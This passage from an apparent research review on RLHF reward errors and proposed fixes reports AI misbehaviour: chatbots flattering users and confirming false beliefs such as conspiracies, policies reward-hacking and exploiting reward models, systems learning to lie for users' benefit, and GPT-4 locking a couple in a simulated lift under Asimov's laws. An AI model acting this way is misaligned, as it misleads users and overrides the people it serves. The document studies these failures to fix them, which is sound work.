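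The user trial was a poor check on the new reward signal. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so the trial partly measured what the update had trained the model to increase. Casper and colleagues had warned about this overlap between training and evaluation. The users' approval also suggests judgment error more than extrapolation error.

It is less certain how much of the harm came from the thumbs signal. Neither account gives the signal's weight or describes a version of the update without it. OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment of several changes made at once, and outsiders can't check it. Still, OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent its admission that it trusted good ratings over experts' doubts.

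### Conversations that may weaken users' judgment

The GPT-4o accounts don't include figures for how often users came to harm. Anthropic has since tried to measure something close to this for its own chatbot, Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. It looked for what it calls disempowerment, which is when a user comes to hold false beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't really their own, or acts against their own values. For example, someone who values a forest might ask a chatbot to write a public comment about a plan to clear it, and submit a text that doesn't express their view.

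A transcript rarely reveals a person's real values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. One language model discarded irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The most common severe rating was for potential to distort a user's beliefs, but it appeared in only 0.076 per cent of conversations. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

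The false beliefs usually came from users, who asked Claude to confirm something they already suspected, such as a conspiracy against them, and Claude did. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, there were signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief and acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship. In another 0.018 per cent, users had acted in ways that didn't reflect their values. Some had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

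Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of positive ratings than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their values.

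This resembles the trial in which shoppers' ratings of a chatbot fell once they learned what they had bought. People who still believe something false have no reason to rate the answer lower. But the low ratings after regretted actions are partly a result of the method, because the researchers often identified those actions by the user's expressions of regret.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model had the same tendency. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, drew 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and applied best-of-n with a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Stronger selection did not change the rate of disempowering answers much. The reward model therefore did not favour these answers as strongly as users' raw ratings might have suggested, but it did little to filter them out either. The prompts were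 artificial, and an average change near zero can hide prompts on which the reward model favours the disempowering answer.

A second Anthropic study looked at conversations in which people asked for personal guidance. It drew on roughly 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026 and used a classifier to check whether Claude pushed back, kept to its position when challenged and gave praise only where it was due. Anthropic reports sycophancy in 9 per cent of these conversations, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison 2026). Users can rarely check an answer on either subject.

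### Large samples and uncertain causes

Only records on this scale can reveal such rare events. If 0.018 per cent of conversations lead to actions that users regret, a trial with a thousand conversations would have an 84 per cent chance of including none of them. At a hundred million conversations a day, the same rate would mean 18,000 cases daily. The records also cover actions with real consequences, whereas participants in the controlled trials of sycophancy mostly reported intentions or made choices with little at stake.

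Rare events are hard to count accurately. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the severe belief distortion that Sharma and colleagues report. More than 95 per cent of the classifier's ratings were within one level of the human rating, but that is a fairly loose test on a scale with only four levels. The classifier probably also misses some cases, because people who regret following advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

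Causes are even harder to establish. Sharma and colleagues found that potential disempowerment became more common in rated conversations from about June 2025, soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models may have contributed, but users may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. People may also have stopped leaving ratings about basic mistakes as models made fewer of them, which would make personal conversations a larger share of those rated.

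The evidence linking disempowerment to approval has a similar weakness, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more challenging answer. People who ask a chatbot to confirm their suspicions may rate everything generously, or may have liked the conversation for its warmth or fluency. The pattern held across different subjects, so the subject alone doesn't explain it. The controlled trials provide the missing comparison, and their results are mostly consistent with the link.

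Companies also decide which of their records to analyse and what to publish. Anthropic's researchers used the company's own models to study its own product, and outsiders can't read the conversations. The researchers did publish their prompts and rating scales, so other companies could repeat the analysis. The researchers who studied Twitter and X worked independently of the company by collecting posts through users' browsers, but this independence also meant they couldn't change the algorithm and observe the effects.

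### Bad incentives or a mistaken inference

Many people would explain all this by money. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* notes that platforms earn advertising revenue by capturing attention. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a New York Times investigation similarly found that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success for ChatGPT. The newspaper identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases show how serious the harm may be, but not how common it is or how much the chatbot contributed.

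Kleinberg and colleagues argue that a platform can harm its users even when it has no incentive to. The platform in their model earns nothing from engagement and aims only to make users better off. It still harms them, because it assumes that people want whatever they spend time on.

Session records alone can't show which explanation is right. In the numerical example, a well-meaning platform that assumed long sessions meant users were happy could end up with content that gave people 20 items and no benefit. A greedy platform that understood its users perfectly could choose the same content. The explanations differ in how a company should respond to better evidence about its users, since one that had made an honest mistake would use the evidence, while one that cared only about revenue would use it only if doing so increased revenue.

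Some evidence suggests that platforms made honest mistakes. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts on seven large platforms agreed that many companies already use predicted survey answers in their rankings, and that this can improve user retention. Platforms that ignored such answers may therefore have hurt their own business as well as their users. But engagement remains the dominant signal. Milli and colleagues say this is because survey answers are scarce and hard to predict, and because advertising rewards time on the platform.

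The GPT-4o episode fits both explanations, mistaken inference and bad incentives. OpenAI says it misread user feedback, and it withdrew the update within days of seeing the results. But a company has good reason to prefer that account to one about profit, and if it measures success by how often people return, it will more easily believe that a popular update is a good one. Bad incentives may do much of their harm by discouraging companies from questioning inferences that suit them.

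The mistaken inference can also occur in systems that don't sell attention. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Latticing*, point out that a personal assistant which learns from behaviour will tend to repeat it, for example by finishing the homework of a student who wants to master the subject. They built an assistant that tried to infer people's motives from several days of computer use. Twelve participants judged that its actions met their underlying needs better than a comparison system's and were just as useful immediately. The inferred motives were deeper than the comparison system's descriptions but were rated slightly less accurate, at 1.30 against 1.72 on a scale from −3 to 3. An assistant that infers motives can get them wrong, and a study of twelve people is too small to show how often.

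## Tests of proposed repairs

Some repairs try to stop a policy from exploiting a reward model's mistakes about unfamiliar answers. They leave the raters' judgments uncorrected, so they can reduce extrapolation error but not judgment error. The simplest, the KL penalty and early stopping, keep the policy near the base policy without identifying which scores are wrong, so they also prevent real improvements. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, a policy trained against a single reward model needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to avoid overoptimisation, which noticeably lowered its final gold score. Following Aouad and colleagues' rule, developers can let the policy move further from the base policy as they collect more comparisons.

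### A harsher penalty for unusual answers

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose replacing the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}-1\right]$$

Suppose a policy always gives the same answer, which the base policy gives with probability *p*. The KL divergence is log(1/*p*), while the chi-squared divergence is 1/*p* − 1. These are 3.9 and 49 when *p* is 0.02, and 13.8 and 999,999 when *p* is one in a million, so the chi-squared penalty for relying on a very rare answer is far larger. The Rényi divergence of order 2, which Zhang and colleagues favour for heavy-tailed scores, is log(1 + χ²).

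The proposal comes with a guarantee. Let *r* be the correlation between score and true reward across the base policy's answers. Then

$$\frac{\text{rise in true reward}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\frac{\text{rise in score}}{\sigma_{\text{score}}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where each σ is a standard deviation under the base policy. To see why, split the score into a part proportional to true reward and an error uncorrelated with it. Moving away from the base policy can raise the average error by at most √χ² of the error's standard deviations. The right-hand side subtracts that maximum, and whatever rise remains must be real.

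In the earlier example with three answers, score and quality have a correlation of 0.88, although the reward model ranks the worst answer first. Maximising the score minus the penalty based on this guarantee produces A 95 per cent of the time and C 5 per cent. Mean quality is then 0.875, compared with 0.743 for the base policy and at most 0.862 with a KL penalty of any strength. But choosing the right penalty requires knowing *r*, which depends on the true qualities. A developer who estimates *r* from raters' labels gets a guarantee only about quality as the raters judge it.

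Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty on simulated tasks and on a chatbot, where they treated a larger reward model's scores as the true reward. In one simulated task, a system gave insulin to diabetic patients, and the score it optimised put too much weight on the cost of insulin. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, with each penalty set to the strength that worked best.

| Training | Chatbot | Insulin (thousands) |
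|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 9.16 | −599.0 |
| Base policy, no training | 16.37 | −72.6 |
| KL penalty on actions | 16.81 | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | 16.94 | −74.8 |
| Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | same as above | −47.6 |

For the chatbot, using a penalty mattered much more than which penalty was used. Results with the two penalties differed by 0.13, less than the standard deviation of 0.27 between runs with the KL penalty. In the insulin task, a policy can stay close to the base policy's actions by giving slightly less insulin than the base policy each time, yet the patient's glucose gradually moves far outside the healthy range. Penalising unusual situations as well as unusual actions prevents this. The distinction disappears for single chatbot answers, but it would matter for a system that acts over many steps.

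These results somewhat overstate how well the method works, because Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the best penalty strength. They also found that a policy optimised hard enough against the larger reward model could exploit that model too.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train for the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the score. The resulting penalty is similar, but the guarantee is tighter. For the policy in the three-answer example, the original guaranteed rise in quality is at least 0.09, while the newer one is at least 0.13, which equals the actual rise. In simulated environments, their method had better worst-case results than the earlier one, as expected, since it optimises the worst case. Its average results were also higher and less variable over a wide range of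 correlations.

### Several reward models instead of one

Another way to find untrustworthy scores is to fit several reward models and look for disagreement. The policy then maximises either the lowest score or the average score minus a penalty for disagreement:

$$r_{\text{lowest}}=\min_i r_i \qquad\qquad r_{\text{penalised}}=\bar r-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_i(r_i)$$

Suppose five reward models score an off-topic answer at 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0, and all score a good answer at 0.5. The off-topic answer has the higher average, 0.56. But its lowest score is 0.1, and subtracting half the variance (λ = 0.5) reduces its average to 0.30, so either rule favours the good answer. If all five models gave the off-topic answer 2.0, both rules would favour it.

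*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* was the first test of this idea on language models. It fitted five small reward models to the same gold-model labels, changing only the random seed. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 draws, neither of the two rules led to overoptimisation. The final gold score was about 30 per cent higher than with a single reward model, or 75 per cent higher when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Averaging the five scores still led to overoptimisation with the noisy labels. In reinforcement learning, the two rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a KL penalty to eliminate it. A penalty weight of 0.01 was enough, a twentieth of what a single reward model required, and it caused no notable loss of quality.

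Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic after using human comparisons. For each task and model size, they fitted 25 reward models from five language models they had pretrained separately. The 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary comparisons. Yet when two reward models with different pretraining scored the same 16 answers, they gave their top scores to different answers more than half the time.

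Ensembles helped most when their members had different pretraining. When such an ensemble selected summaries by best-of-n, a larger reward model scored the selected summary higher than one from the base policy 90 per cent of the time, compared with 87.3 per cent for an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining and 85.3 per cent for a typical single model.

Even the more varied ensembles missed some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot to be helpful, the share of its answers in list format rose to about 50 per cent. In the human comparisons, about 8 per cent of both chosen and rejected answers were lists, so the raters had shown no preference for them. A policy trained to summarise doubled the length of its summaries, although raters had preferred only slightly longer ones. Another, trained for factual accuracy, learned to write short summaries that left out numbers.

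The ensemble could not reveal these errors because its members shared them. Reward models fitted to the same comparisons may disagree about borderline answers but extrapolate in the same direction far from the data. Judgment errors are even harder to detect with an ensemble, since every member learns them from the labels. If 60 per cent of raters prefer a false answer, five perfectly calibrated reward models will all score it 0.41 above the correction, and their agreement will wrongly suggest that the score is reliable.

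Later work has mostly reduced the computation that ensembles need. According to a survey in *UMM-RM* (2025), some researchers give one shared network several output layers, while others average the parameters of separately trained models. Small trainable additions to a shared network resisted reward hacking better than separate output layers alone. However, Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that sharing a network makes the ensemble's members more likely to share errors.

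### New labels for the policy's own answers

Fresh labels can correct an error that every member of an ensemble shares, provided that raters recognise it. In the three-answer example, only 2 per cent of random pairs from the base policy compare A with C, the pair that the reward model gets wrong. After optimisation with 1/β at 100, the policy gives C 23 per cent of the time, and 36 per cent of pairs compare A with C. Because optimisation has made this comparison much more common, a new round of labels would quickly train the reward model to score A above C.

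*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* found that the benefits of collecting fresh labels levelled off after three rounds. The same gold model judged every batch. If human raters preferred a response because it flattered them, fresh labels would only repeat their mistake.

### The smallest correction for sycophancy

When a user holds a false belief, developers can judge answers by whether they are true instead of whether raters approve of them. Shapira and colleagues use this standard to derive the smallest change to RLHF that stops sycophancy from rising above the base policy's level.

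They look for the policy closest in KL divergence to the usual RLHF solution, among those that endorse the false belief no more often than the base policy does. Let *p* be the base policy's rate of agreement, and let *m*₁ and *m*₀ again be the average values of e^(*r*/β) for agreeing and correcting answers, where β is the weight of the KL penalty.

A policy can differ from the usual solution in its total probability of agreement, or in the proportions within the agreeing answers and within the correcting ones. The constraint applies only to the total, so the closest policy that satisfies it keeps the proportions within each group the same. If the usual solution agrees too often, the closest policy lowers the probability of agreement to exactly *p*.

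Subtracting a constant λ from the score of every agreeing answer does this, because it multiplies all their weights by e^(−λ/β). The rate of agreement becomes

$$\frac{p\,m_1e^{-\lambda/\beta}}{p\,m_1e^{-\lambda/\beta}+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

This equals *p* when *m*₁e^(−λ/β) = *m*₀. The smallest sufficient penalty is therefore

$$\lambda^{*}=\max\left\{0,\;\beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

The false belief with a 60 per cent majority has one agreeing answer and one correction, so the penalty is the whole score gap of 0.41. When scores are more varied, the penalty can differ considerably from the average gap. In the earlier example, where agreeing answers scored 0.85 higher on average but a few corrections scored very highly, the penalty is 0.33 when β is 1. It is zero when β is 0.5, because optimisation then reduces agreement even without a penalty.

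Calculating a penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the results might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. This penalty prevents agreement with the false beliefs from rising on average, though it could still rise on some prompts and fall on others.

Either version needs a detector for answers that endorse a false belief. Endorsement can be subtle, for example when an answer gives only the evidence that supports the user's belief. A policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses, which would turn a judgment error into an extrapolation error. The correction also does not remove any sycophancy that the base policy already has.

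Shapira and colleagues proved that this correction is the smallest possible but did not train a policy with it. They cite an earlier experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman subtracted a similar agreement signal and reduced sycophancy in best-of-n sampling. No one has yet shown that the minimal correction preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder penalty.

### When correcting one bias feeds another

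*Reward Bias Substitution* (May 2026) gives a reason for caution. It tested a length penalty by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a public 8-billion-parameter reward model. The penalty subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens, with four random seeds for each setting.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
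| Average confidence the policy stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer carried more confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy became more confident and less accurate. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed the damage. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

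According to the paper, the penalty redirected optimisation towards confidence because expressions of doubt take up space and reward models tend to score confident answers highly. This explanation is plausible, but accuracy fell much more than confidence rose. Some of the fall in accuracy may have a simpler cause, such as the policy leaving out useful reasoning to use fewer tokens. The experiment also covered only one policy and one reward model.

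Developers usually test a correction on a fixed set of answers, checking that the reward model no longer favours the unwanted feature. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no test of this kind is sufficient, even if it includes the answers' true quality. The proof constructs four cases that differ only in the base policy and give the same measurements on the fixed answers. Training succeeds cleanly in one case, succeeds with side effects in another, shifts to a different bias in a third, and overcorrects in the fourth.

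The researchers also re-tested two published corrections on five reward models. One correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 across a pool of answers. But best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt, and among those, four of the five models now tended to give shorter answers higher scores. For three of these four, the correlation was stronger than before the correction. In one case, best-of-n accuracy on a mathematics test fell by 3.6 percentage points.

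None of the 30 published corrections in the paper's survey came with enough evidence to rule out substitution. This doesn't mean they failed. Twelve improved the results of optimisation, but their authors did not check whether other biases had grown. The paper recommends testing each correction with best-of-n or a short training run, using at least two base policies, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy. These checks can't detect a shift to a feature that nobody measures.

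The minimal correction for sycophancy should in theory have fewer side effects, because it preserves the proportions within agreeing answers and within correcting ones. It can still affect any feature that differs between the two groups, such as length. In 14,375 answers by eight language models to people who described a personal conflict, those that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter, after allowing for the model and the prompt. Penalising agreement could therefore make answers longer, and penalising length could encourage agreement, although the length experiment found no significant change in sycophancy.

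### Helping raters to judge

Developers can also try to prevent evaluators' judgment errors. Giving evaluators more time may help, but Wen and colleagues' trial did not compare the same people under different time limits. The evaluators whom Casper and colleagues mention had no time limit and still missed most critical errors.

Better information has more direct support, because a chatbot trained on ratings given after the outcome served Liang and colleagues' shoppers better. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, similarly want developers to judge a business plan or clinical recommendation by its results. They warn, however, that a system trained only on results could learn to lie for the user's benefit, for instance by exaggerating how well a treatment works so that a patient keeps taking it. They therefore treat honesty as a constraint the system must not break, even when lying would help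 the user.

Expert help is most useful when raters don't know enough to judge an answer. Kazeev and Phan argue that these raters rely on fluency, confidence and length, so they choose the answer that sounds best. But expert advice doesn't help if the developer gives it too little weight, as OpenAI did with its testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update.

### Written principles

Another option is to judge answers by written principles instead of by raters' preferences. Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, starts with a list of principles in ordinary language. A language model criticises its own answers against a randomly chosen principle and revises them, and the developer trains it on the revisions. A model then judges which of two new answers better follows a principle, and these judgments replace human comparisons in reinforcement learning.

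Principles can explicitly rule out a known judgment error, for example by requiring an assistant to correct false beliefs. But a model still has to apply the principles, and it may make the same errors as the raters, as the sycophantic reward model in *From Constitutions to Control* suggests.

Principles are also open to interpretation. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to operate an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let people come to harm. After a passenger said the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus, GPT-4 locked a couple in the lift to protect them. It later released them under the same rules, reasoning that keeping them there would do more harm than good.

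He and colleagues tested two remedies borrowed from law: rewriting an ambiguous rule until interpreters disagree less about it, and specifying which method of interpretation they should use. On 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations, both remedies made the judgments of a panel of AI interpreters significantly more consistent. Consistency makes the training signal less noisy, but it doesn't show that the interpretation is right, because the interpreters could all adopt the same bad reading, much as the members of an ensemble can share an error.

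### Agreed standards for an assistant

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences should not be the target at all. Developers usually ask raters which answer is more helpful, truthful or harmless, not which one they would enjoy. The comparisons are therefore evidence about a standard, and training should aim at that standard. For a general-purpose chatbot, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose the ideal of a good assistant.

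Such an assistant would admit that it may not know what a user wants. When a choice is hard, it would help the user make an informed decision without pretending to know the best option. It would also recognise that a person's values can matter more than an immediate request, and refuse to harm others.

The people affected by each kind of system would negotiate its standards, and they would not have to give every preference equal weight. If most users enjoyed a chatbot that reproduced copyrighted stories, a reward model fitted to their preferences would favour copying. A negotiated standard could instead give copyright holders a veto.

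An obvious objection is that someone still has to set and interpret the standards. Kazeev and Phan add that a negotiation between people with bad values may endorse those values. Where bribery is normal, for instance, the parties might agree that an assistant should help to arrange bribes. Kazeev and Phan would instead fix some requirements in advance: an assistant should be competent, within limits set by accuracy, honesty and the rule of law. The first objection still applies, because they accept that a commercial assistant will have to write persuasive sales pitches, and someone must decide where persuasion becomes dishonesty.

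Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that actual agreement is not always necessary. When a system hardly affects anyone but its user, people who disagree can each use their own system. In other cases, developers could follow the standards that people would agree to if they negotiated. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also expect people to agree more easily on principles than on how to weigh everyone's preferences against one another.

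The last point is their best answer, because a developer who trains on preferences already makes the same kind of decision when choosing the raters, the instructions and the weight of each judgment. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a similar argument by Baum and Slavkovik that combining people's preferences can merely move such choices elsewhere. The appeal to hypothetical agreement is weaker, since someone has to decide what people would have agreed to.

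The reply also does less to answer the problem of interpretation. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests supplementing written principles with human decisions on example cases from varied contexts and cultures, much like legal precedents. This would narrow the possible readings, but the people who decide the cases can make mistakes too. A standard that requires an assistant to correct false beliefs justifies overruling the 60 per cent of raters who prefer agreement only if whoever applies it knows that the belief is false.
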